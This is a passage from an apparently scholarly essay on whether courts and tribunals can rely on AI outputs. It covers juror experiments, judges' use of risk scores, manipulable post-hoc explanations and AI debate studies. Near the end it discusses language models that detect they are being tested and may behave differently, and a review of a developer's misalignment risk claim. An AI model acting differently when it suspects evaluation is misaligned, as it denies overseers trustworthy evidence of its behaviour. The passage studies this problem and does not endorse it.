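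Part of that advantage may come from the different numbers the two groups saw. The best record in the experiment, 99 out of 100 correct for both matches and non-matches, is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 99, while some jurors in the other group read ratios in the thousands or millions. But the counts are clearly useful in practice because they show both kinds of error. A juror who hears only that a system identifies the right person 99% of the time doesn't know how often it identifies the wrong one.

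Jurors may give less weight to testing than to the person who describes it. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) found that an examiner's background and experience strongly affected how jurors rated forensic evidence. Scientific testing of the method made some difference in an online experiment and none in a more realistic jury simulation. The National Institute of Justice describes a related experiment by Schweitzer in which experience again mattered more than validation, although it didn't seem to change the verdicts. A vendor's engineer with 20 years in the business could therefore reassure jurors more than a good validation study would.

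Jurors do seem to take a bad record into account. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) told mock jurors how an examiner had scored on blind tests, which examiners take without knowing that they are tests. Errors on these tests made examiners less persuasive. But a high score didn't produce more convictions than no score, which suggests that jurors assume an examiner is good unless they hear otherwise. In a second study, with 1,420 people, cross-examination further reduced guilty votes when the examiner had scored badly.

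Cross-examination doesn't always have that effect. In *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), it made no difference to verdicts, and neither did most of the more cautious wordings of the examiner's conclusion. Only the weakest wording, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, led to fewer convictions. The experiments differed in several ways, but a lawyer probably does better by citing a poor test score than by complaining generally about certainty.

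### Warnings that make jurors doubt everything

Courts have long warned juries about eyewitnesses, and experiments on those warnings are the best guide to how a warning about machine evidence might work. In 2012 New Jersey introduced a detailed jury instruction that explains how memory works and lists the features of a reliable identification, such as a lineup of at least six people run by an officer who doesn't know which one is the suspect.

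Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a video, about 35 minutes long, of a murder trial. In one version, the police had followed good practice when a witness picked out the defendant. In the other, they had broken nearly every rule in the New Jersey instruction. The judge read either that instruction or a short, standard one.

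Papailiou and colleagues describe two other experiments. Greene tested an older warning, the *Telfaire* instruction, and Pawlenko and colleagues tested a 24-slide presentation that taught jurors how to assess an identification.

| Experiment | What jurors got | Convictions, weak identification | Convictions, strong identification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 23% | 26% | 3 points |
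| | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Greene | No *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| | *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
| | Slides | 16% | 55% | 39 points |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions but did not help jurors distinguish a good identification from a bad one. Greene's result was worse, because jurors could tell the difference until the judge warned them.

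On this evidence, general warnings like those the Rule 707 committee suggested and Wisconsin requires with risk scores would probably lead people to discount good and bad outputs alike. That would help if, for example, the match were the only evidence against Hale and a wrongful conviction counted ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal. It would do harm if the output were very reliable, or if a tribunal had to weigh both kinds of error equally.

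The slides' success suggests a better warning is possible. But it isn't clear why they worked, since the New Jersey instruction also listed the features jurors should look for. Pawlenko's jurors were students who read a short account of the case, and they may have found it easier to apply what they had learned than people who watched a video and listened to a judge. Courts may also be reluctant to let anyone give jurors a lesson with slides.

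For machine evidence, the equivalent of the slides would connect the record to the case. A judge could tell the jury that the system was right on 72 of 80 frames without heavy spectacles and 8 of 20 with them, then have the jurors look at the frame in the case. None of these experiments tested such an instruction, so it too might only make jurors more doubtful.

### What judges do with risk scores

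Judges see many more scores than jurors do, but the scores seem to have changed their decisions very little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for some decisions but not others. When they received one, they followed it 70% of the time, but their decisions were no better at separating defendants who went on to reoffend from those who didn't than decisions made without it.

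The 70% overstates the PSA's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. Researchers who pooled 22 less rigorous studies did find that jailing and reoffending fell slightly after courts introduced such tools, but they considered the evidence weak.

Judges often overrule the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance by judges in the research so far. Lay people in online experiments, by contrast, followed most of a model's wrong advice. Judges may differ because they have their own information and their own views about punishment.

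Whether judges are right to overrule a score depends on the tool and the judge. In one study of bail decisions, the PSA's recommendations were wrong, and too harsh, more often than the judges' decisions. But a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues found that a more complex model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with judges' actual decisions. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool tended to give black defendants longer sentences.

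Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges with an algorithm and found that some made better decisions than it did. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

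## What changes when the explanation comes from an interested party?

An interested party can usually choose among several accurate explanations of an output and present the most helpful to its case, so a favourable explanation is weak evidence that the output is right. In some experiments, hearing from the other side improved lay people's judgments, while in others it only made them doubt everyone. The other side probably helps most when it can run the system itself and present new results.

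### Many accurate explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations computed after a model has produced its output, such as counterfactuals and feature attributions, fail when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests.

One argument starts with the explainer's incentives. An engineer debugging her own model wants to find its faults, so she will pick whichever explanation reveals them. A bank that has refused a loan knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it gains most from an explanation that offers no grounds for doing so.

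The customer needs a true explanation, since a false one won't help her contest the refusal or succeed next time. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. An analyst can measure how the output shifts when the customer's details change slightly, how she compares with other customers, or how far she was from approval. Each of these is a fact about the model, but nothing in the mathematics makes any one of them the true reason.

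The bank therefore determines what explanation the customer hears, because it chooses the method, its settings, the people to compare her with and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues used public datasets to show how much freedom this gives. The pretrial tool described earlier had three counterfactuals for one defendant, but a common type of model had more than 100 for each person in a dataset of German borrowers. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their attributions for the same patient could be quite different. In another test, the attributions for a breast cancer model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from those for a model trained on random labels, where there was no real pattern to learn.

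An examiner can check whether an explanation reflects the model only if she can run the model. But if she can run it, she can test it directly for whatever worries her, such as discrimination, and ignore the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial settings these explanations are "either trivial or harmful".

### What selection does to the evidence

A made-up calculation shows why the freedom to choose a method matters. Suppose the prosecutor's analyst knows ten ways to compute a heat map for the match against Martin Hale. Each method has a 90% chance of leaving his spectacles unmarked if the match doesn't depend on them, and a 20% chance if it does.

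If the judge chose one method in advance, an unmarked map would be useful evidence, because it would be 4.5 times as likely when the match doesn't depend on the spectacles as when it does (0.9/0.2). But if the analyst tries all ten methods and shows the jury only the most helpful map, she will find an unmarked one 89% of the time even when the match does depend on the spectacles (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and almost always when it doesn't. An unmarked map is then only 1.12 times as likely when the match doesn't depend on the spectacles, so the jury learns almost nothing from it.

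The calculation treats the ten methods as independent. Real methods often make the same mistakes, so the analyst would have fewer chances to find the map she wants.

### How often the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature attribution at work. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

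The researchers then compared six popular explanation methods. They trained a neural network to predict the risk labels that COMPAS, the program used on Eric Loomis, gave to defendants. The network used only seven facts about each person. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank those facts in opposite orders for some defendants. With news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the most important words in the same position. But when two of the methods scored patches of photographs, their rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90.

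Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. A tribunal member is unlikely to do better when two experts defend conflicting heat maps.

### Replies to the argument

These methods measure different things, so a defender could say that they don't contradict one another. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods differ in this way but see it as the problem, because the provider decides what to measure. An adjudicator can take that decision away from the provider, and the ambiguity does much less harm when the judge or the opponent asks the question. For example, "Why did the tool label him high risk?" may have many answers, but "Would he still be high risk without the pending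 charge?" has only one.

Bordt and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they call explanations useless to an examiner who can run the system. She can't test everything, and an explanation may show her where to start, as the mechanistic account did with Hale's spectacles. Bordt and colleagues are more cautious about models simple enough to read. They expect these models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

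Later researchers have mostly built on the argument. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more often. A party would then have fewer conflicting explanations to choose from, but methods can agree and still be wrong about the model, and the vendor would control the training.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou examine why a provider might exploit the fact that one decision can have several explanations. It might want to avoid liability, favour some groups of people over others or make more money. It needn't lie, because the explanation it selects can be technically correct. They ran ten counterfactual programs on one refused credit applicant, and nine found explanations, which varied widely. Goethals and colleagues note that this variety can help applicants who receive several explanations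 instead of one.

### An explanation that left out race

Developers can also make explanation tools hide what a model relies on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how a misleading explanation affects people with some legal training. The law students they first surveyed most wanted a bail model to ignore race and gender, and to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

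Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each explanation predicted at least 97% of the model's outputs correctly.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
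| An explanation that included none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that included jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 88%. The students responded sensibly to what they read, rejecting the model when they could see that it used race and mostly accepting it when they couldn't. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent them from accepting it.

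The experiment also shows that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly without including the facts the model uses. A vendor could truthfully tell a court that its explanation matches the model's outputs 98% of the time, even if the explanation hides discrimination.

In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations themselves, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that explanations are safer when the recipient asks the questions.

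### What each side could shade or detect

The four kinds of explanation give a proponent different opportunities, and they differ in what an opponent needs to expose the problem.

| | What a proponent can select or shade | Who could detect it | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process description | Which steps to mention, and whether to describe the published design or the program that actually ran | A lawyer who reads the records; a software expert | Search records, every edited copy of the input, sometimes the source code |
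| Counterfactual explanation | Which of many true changes to report | Anyone who can run the system on altered inputs | A working copy of the system, but not its code |
| Mechanistic account | Which components to name, what to call them, and how much of the computation to leave untraced | A researcher who specialises in such models | The model's internals, and a good deal of time |
| Track record | Which tests, conditions and kinds of error to report | A statistician, or an independent tester | All the test results, or a working copy and cases with known answers |

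A written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to slant, because a model can write a persuasive one for either answer. With feature attributions, the proponent can choose the method and the comparison, but an expert can often recompute the attributions with only a working copy of the system.

An opponent can confirm a counterfactual by running the system once, but that won't reveal the counterfactuals the proponent left out. A mechanistic account is the hardest to check, because few people have the skills and a vendor may refuse to share the model's internals. A flattering track record is easier to challenge, because an opponent can run a new test and show that the vendor's figure is wrong for cases like the one in dispute.

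### Do opposing experts help jurors?

In *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect juries from weak science that judges let through. Levett and Kovera's *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* tested whether contrary evidence does so. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Depending on the version, the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods.

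An opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony but didn't help them notice flaws. Jurors voted guilty more often when the prosecution called an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods, so the prosecution would have gained from calling one even when the defence's research was sound.

Research on eyewitness experts is similarly discouraging. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of them. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors got better at telling good identifications from bad ones, and jurors improved in only two.

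An opposing expert did help jurors in one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, in which Kovera reviews three decades of such work. The expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw in a study and how it undermined the conclusion. Cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a test was unreliable or measured the wrong thing.

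Kovera also reports that lawyers are poor at finding the flaws themselves. When she and her colleagues showed lawyers a proposed expert's research, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, regardless of its quality. The lawyers questioned the design of the good study as often as the designs of the flawed ones, so their objections would give jurors little help in deciding what to doubt.

Jury discussion may make cross-examination more useful. *Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment in which cross-examination that exposed the flaws in weak scientific evidence made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. The paper suggests that some earlier studies found no benefit from cross-examination because their jurors never deliberated.

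The content of the opposing expert's testimony also matters. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. In some versions, a defence expert explained in general terms how fingerprint comparison can go wrong. In others, the expert had examined the print and concluded either that it was unsuitable for comparison or that it wasn't the defendant's. All three rebuttals made the prosecution's evidence less persuasive to jurors, but the two with new findings did so most. Their effect also depended on whether a juror worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty.

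The experiment varied the rebuttal but not the quality of the original match, so it shows that new findings persuade jurors but does not show that they make jurors more accurate. Findings about the disputed print do at least give jurors information about the case before them. In Hale's trial, an expert who lectured on the weaknesses of face recognition would mostly add doubt. If she had instead run the unbrightened frame and found another man at the top of the list, jurors would have a specific reason to reject the match.

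### Two AI advocates and a less informed judge

AI safety researchers have studied a similar contest, which they call debate. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a hearing at which only the proponent explains the output.

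*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Trained human judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The advocates, versions of the now outdated GPT-4, had the full story, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from it.

Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one advocate and 88% with two. Since the single advocate was wrong half the time, this means a sensitivity of 56 points with one advocate and 76 with two. Transcripts had the same 900-word limit in both designs, so the debates gave judges a second side without a longer explanation. This is the most direct evidence that an opponent can help more than a fuller explanation from the proponent.

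In tests, AI judges became less accurate when a single advocate was more persuasive, but more accurate when two opposing debaters were both more persuasive. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story.

Debate had a smaller advantage in the newest experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic. The advocates had no hidden text to quote, so the judges had to weigh the arguments themselves.

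After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. But the debate group started lower and finished only nine points ahead, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, chance could account for that gap. The group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

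Combining several people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who deliberated after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. This conflicts with the more hopeful finding on deliberation after cross-examination, but the tasks were too different to show which result would apply to a real jury.

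Debate may help least when people start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims. A juror who is sure that face recognition never fails might be similarly hard to persuade.

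Style can also affect who wins. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length or fallacies. Verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could plausibly be between 3 and 14 points.

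The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But only one side used each manipulation, and that imbalance is a realistic worry in court because a vendor can pay for practised witnesses when a public defender often can't.

Hearing an opposing advocate is better than hearing only one side, because a lone advocate has little trouble defending a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made AI advisers more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answers. People also followed AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

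Two advocates helped most when the judge could rely on verified evidence, which fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations work. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't. The most useful extra information an opponent could bring about a disputed output is usually a test result.

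### Letting the other side run the system

Bordt and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. At the lower level, an examiner can give the system any input and see its output. This lets her check a counterfactual, look for discrimination in cases she has chosen, or measure accuracy on cases with known answers. She doesn't need the source code, so a vendor has less reason to cite trade secrecy. Bordt and colleagues add that researchers still need to work out which legal questions such testing can answer.

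At the higher level, the examiner also gets the code and the training data. She can then look for things ordinary testing might miss, such as the undisclosed function in New York City's DNA program, but this is much more expensive.

The research licences mentioned in the draft Rule 707 note could provide the lower level of access. An expert hired by Hale's lawyer could use one to test how much the brightening and the spectacles mattered.

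The defence expert is an interested party too. She could try forty edits of the frame and tell the jury about only the three in which Hale dropped down the list. Both sides could limit this by giving the judge a list of planned tests before running any, and then handing over every result. That would restore most of the value that evidence loses when a party can choose which results to report. US federal judges can also appoint their own expert, who has less reason to favour either side.

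Access is of little use to someone who can't afford an expert, and many people who challenge a benefit decision don't even have a lawyer. An independent body could test a welfare office's model once, on past claims whose correct outcomes are known, and publish its error rates for different kinds of claim. Every claimant and tribunal member could then use the same figures, and the office couldn't choose which ones they saw.

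## Can an adjudicator rightly rely on an output that nobody can explain?

An adjudicator can rightly rely on an output that nobody can explain if good tests show that the system is reliable enough for the decision, and the disputed case resembles the tested cases. But good test results don't give the person affected a reason she can contest. They are also weak evidence about new conditions, rare but serious errors, and models that may behave differently when they detect a test.

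Some philosophers and lawyers think an adjudicator can rely on an unexplained output if the model has proven reliable. Others think a decision must rest on reasons that the adjudicator can examine and the affected person can dispute. They disagree partly because they mix two aims, getting the answer right and giving somebody reasons for it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The usual argument for relying on results alone comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

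On this view, regulators should approve a model as they would a drug, for the particular uses in which trials have shown it works. A hospital that insisted on an explanation might reject the most accurate model, and some patients would then go undiagnosed.

The comparison between medicine and courts is imperfect. Drug regulators examine trials before a drug goes on sale, whereas a judge may first hear how a system was tested from the party who wants to use its output. Doctors also see many patients and may notice if a treatment stops working, while a juror usually sees one case.

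### More than a high score

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a philosophical version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. They wrote about computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a person can justifiably believe a result without following the steps herself if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true results most of the time.

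She does need grounds for thinking that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers check that the program computes what they intended and that its results match observations.
- **Robustness.** Researchers check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak and differed by 5–10% on how many people would fall ill.
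- **History.** The techniques used to build the program have a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists vouch for the assumptions. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A high accuracy score isn't enough on its own. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a neural network that supposedly recognised criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. He doesn't accept that it was reliable, because its developers had no theory of crime to support the result and had only matched facial traits between two sets of photographs. So even a defender of unexplained outputs wants some description of the process along with the track record, though not a mechanistic account. The draft Rule 707 makes much the same compromise.

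*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a computer's results can't simply assume those results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. But most jurors don't know how to verify software, so they have to rely on somebody who does.

### Learning from experts or deferring to them

Courts had this problem long before AI. They call experts because judges and jurors don't know the subject, then ask the judges and jurors to decide which expert is right. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) calls this the expert paradox and draws two possible solutions from a 1993 article by Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller. An expert can educate jurors until they can decide for themselves, or jurors can defer to the expert's opinion. Allen and Miller suggested that the law usually aims to educate.

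Cheng thinks education is hopeless in the time a trial allows. He would have jurors defer to the expert's field as a whole rather than to the individual expert. They would decide whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of deciding whether it does. He would also abolish the reliability screening that judges have done since *Daubert*. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, call his proposal one of the most constructive critiques of that system.

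The law has sometimes required this kind of deference. In the 1940s, a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was a child's father although blood tests had excluded him. After an outcry over such verdicts, a 1952 model law required courts to accept the tests if all the experts agreed that a man was not the father. If the experts disagreed, the court had to consider all the evidence.

An adjudicator will find it harder to defer to a field about one output of one system. Researchers may agree that dark images cause face recognition errors, but few may have tested the vendor's system, and they won't have a settled view on whether the system was right about Martin Hale. Cheng accepts a similar limit for eyewitnesses. Jurors would take as given that people are worse at identifying someone of another race, but would decide for themselves whether to believe a particular witness.

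Somebody also has to decide whose consensus counts. Cheng acknowledges that his rule would have done little to stop courts from accepting bite-mark evidence while the examiners believed in it. He replies that the other rules of the time did no better, which is true but not very reassuring. The same problem can arise with a commercial AI system, because the people who know it best often work for the company that sells it.

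### How much jurors can learn

Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews research on how jurors handle technical evidence and is more hopeful about education. In Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses, they asked experts 257 questions across 50 civil trials that researchers studied. Only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts moderately or highly defensible. Where the verdicts were weaker, he blamed the lawyers' strategy and confusing verdict forms more than the jurors.

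A defensible verdict can still be wrong, and other findings suggest that many people struggle with scientific evidence. In one survey, only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. Jurors have particular trouble with probabilities, and many people mistake a 1% chance of a random DNA match for a 99% chance of guilt.

Teaching can help jurors with technical evidence. In a mock trial about DNA evidence, jurors did better when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Deliberation improved understanding most among jurors with less formal education. Taking notes and asking questions didn't help, but the trial lasted only an hour and had just two experts.

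Hans points out that jurors need to understand evidence well enough to apply it to the case, not as well as an expert does. An expert could help them do that by explaining what the testers measured and how the disputed case differs from the tests, even though no expert could explain how a face-matching network reached its answer. The jurors can see for themselves that a frame is dark or that the robber wore heavy glasses.

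Jurors could therefore defer to specialists about the error rate and learn enough to judge whether it applies. This seems more practical than deference or education alone, but it is only a proposal. Cheng himself says that researchers still need to test whether deference works better than education.

### Reasons for the person affected

US police generally need probable cause to search a home. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, argues that the police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. On this view, probable cause isn't a matter of numerical probability.

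Suppose a program identifies houses that contain illegal guns and is right 95% of the time, but nobody can say why it chose a particular house. Brennan-Marquez argues that its output alone would not justify a search, because the judge could not tell whether the program chose the house because of a suspicious purchase or the owner's religion. He says judges use explanations to identify the values at stake and ask whether they are properly balanced. He thinks this takes prudence more than intelligence, so a more intelligent program wouldn't remove the need for it.

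*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017) accepts his argument about probable cause but questions his broader claim that machines can't provide the explanations the law needs. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is closer to him on the broader claim. She argues that satisfying the usual motives for wanting a right to explanation requires something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system.

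The reason for a decision doesn't always have to come from the model. If a model flags a benefit claim and an official then finds undeclared wages in the records, the office can refuse the claim because of the wages. The claimant can dispute them without knowing what prompted the flag. This won't work when the output is the ground for the decision, as when a judge detains someone because of a risk score.

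Giving reasons can also make decisions more accurate, because claimants can correct errors with facts about their lives that the model didn't have. Suppose an office refuses 100 claims on the advice of a model that is right about 95 of them. Without reasons, the five honest claimants don't know what to dispute. If the office gives reasons and four of the five can disprove them, only one wrongful refusal remains.

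But the two aims can also conflict. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have some obligation to follow them. A doctor who did so might be unable to tell a patient why she needed an operation, and the patient would then find it harder to take part in the decision.

Nobody can settle such conflicts by measuring accuracy. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, makes the related point that evidence law also has to serve practical, political and social purposes. A society might reasonably accept a few more errors so that people can understand and challenge what the state does to them.

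### When more explanation would change the decision

If the only aim is to get the answer right, an adjudicator can work out when to rely on an output. Suppose that wrongly rejecting the output does 1 unit of harm and wrongly accepting it does 9. If *p* is the chance that the output is right, relying on it does 9(1 − *p*) units of harm on average, and rejecting it does *p* units. Relying on it therefore does less harm on average when *p* is above 90%.

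Now suppose the system is right 95% of the time in the conditions its testers covered and 60% of the time outside them. If *q* is the chance that this case lies outside those conditions, then:

> *p* = 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* = 0.95 − 0.35*q*

This falls below 90% once *q* exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. The adjudicator can therefore rely on an output that nobody can explain if she is at least 86% sure that the case resembles the tests.

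The table shows how much the adjudicator would gain from a perfect check of whether the case lies inside the tested conditions. She would rely on the output if it did and reject the output otherwise.

| Chance that the case lies outside (*q*) | Chance that the output is right (*p*) | Best decision without a check | Average cost without a check | Average cost with a check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
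| 2% | 94.3% | Rely | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 91.5% | Rely | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 88.0% | Reject | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 67.0% | Reject | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The check is most valuable when *q* is near 14%, because the adjudicator could then reasonably decide either way. When she is already almost certain whether the case is inside or outside the tested conditions, a check will rarely change her decision.

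Real checks are imperfect, so the strength of their evidence matters. If *q* starts at 20%, a reassuring finding can bring it below 14% only if that finding is more than 1.5 times as likely inside the tested conditions as outside them. In the earlier heat-map calculation, a map made by a method the judge chose in advance was 4.5 times as likely if the match didn't depend on Hale's spectacles as if it did. Evidence that strong would cut *q* from 20% to about 5%. The map the analyst picked from ten was only 1.12 times as likely, and evidence that weak would leave *q* at 18%. A fluent rationale wouldn't change *q* at all if a model could write it equally well in either case.

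The 60% is the least certain number in the example because nobody has tested the system in those conditions. If the true figure were 30%, the adjudicator could accept a *q* of less than 8%.

In Hale's case, the system was right in only 80% of its night-time tests, so showing that his frame resembles the test frames can't bring the match up to 90%. The prosecutor would need other evidence against him.

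### Conditions outside the tests

The Ariane 5 failure shows how a good record can mislead. According to Durán, the rocket's engineers reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's different flight path. About 37 seconds after launch, one measurement of the rocket's speed was too large for the software to store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, but somebody who understood the code could have found it before launch.

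This is the best argument for understanding a system even when its record is excellent. The record covers the conditions the testers thought of, and understanding the system can reveal others that matter.

Durán agrees that reliability depends on conditions. He gives the example of a face recognition system that worked well until people began to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. He would stop relying on it for masked faces until its developers had adapted it, but he would not conclude that it had never been reliable. That is sensible if somebody notices the change, but a change less obvious than masks, such as a new camera that compresses its images differently, might go unnoticed.

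### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one terrible mistake can make us stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it barely affects the system's average performance. Durán thinks this standard is too strict, since every system makes mistakes. He suggests running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, and someone should look for the cause.

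That advice is useful to a developer but less useful to an adjudicator. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so even an unusual error would recur. Somebody also has to recognise the output as an error before running the test, and the parties may disagree about whether it is one.

Ruling out rare errors also takes many tests. If wrongly accepting an output is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the adjudicator needs to be 99.9% sure the output is right before accepting it. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 3,000 error-free tests to support that figure.

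Reasons can reveal errors that tests miss. Durán describes a patient named Kathryn, whom a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Testers might not have thought to include pet owners, but Kathryn could have explained the mistake immediately if somebody had shown her the list of prescriptions.

### Models that suspect a test

Some language models can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Suppose testers run a model through 100 scenarios to check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and in 96 of them it writes that it may be in a test.

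This would leave the testers with little evidence about whether the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Even if the model behaved perfectly in the other four scenarios, its rate of bad behaviour when it suspected nothing could plausibly be as high as 53%. The model might also have suspected a test in those four scenarios without writing it down.

The same problem makes improvements hard to interpret. If a new version of the model broke the rules less often than the old one but suspected more often that it was being tested, the improvement could come from better behaviour, the extra suspicion, or both.

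For such a model, every real case may differ from the tests in the way that matters most, so an adjudicator can't lower *q* by showing that the subject, wording and documents all resemble those in the tests. The problem is much less serious for a face-matching network, which receives only a photograph, with no task description that could indicate a test.

### An outside review of a developer's claim

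METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged a claim of this kind in October 2026. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, where misalignment means that the models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed as a best guess, but for a different reason. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

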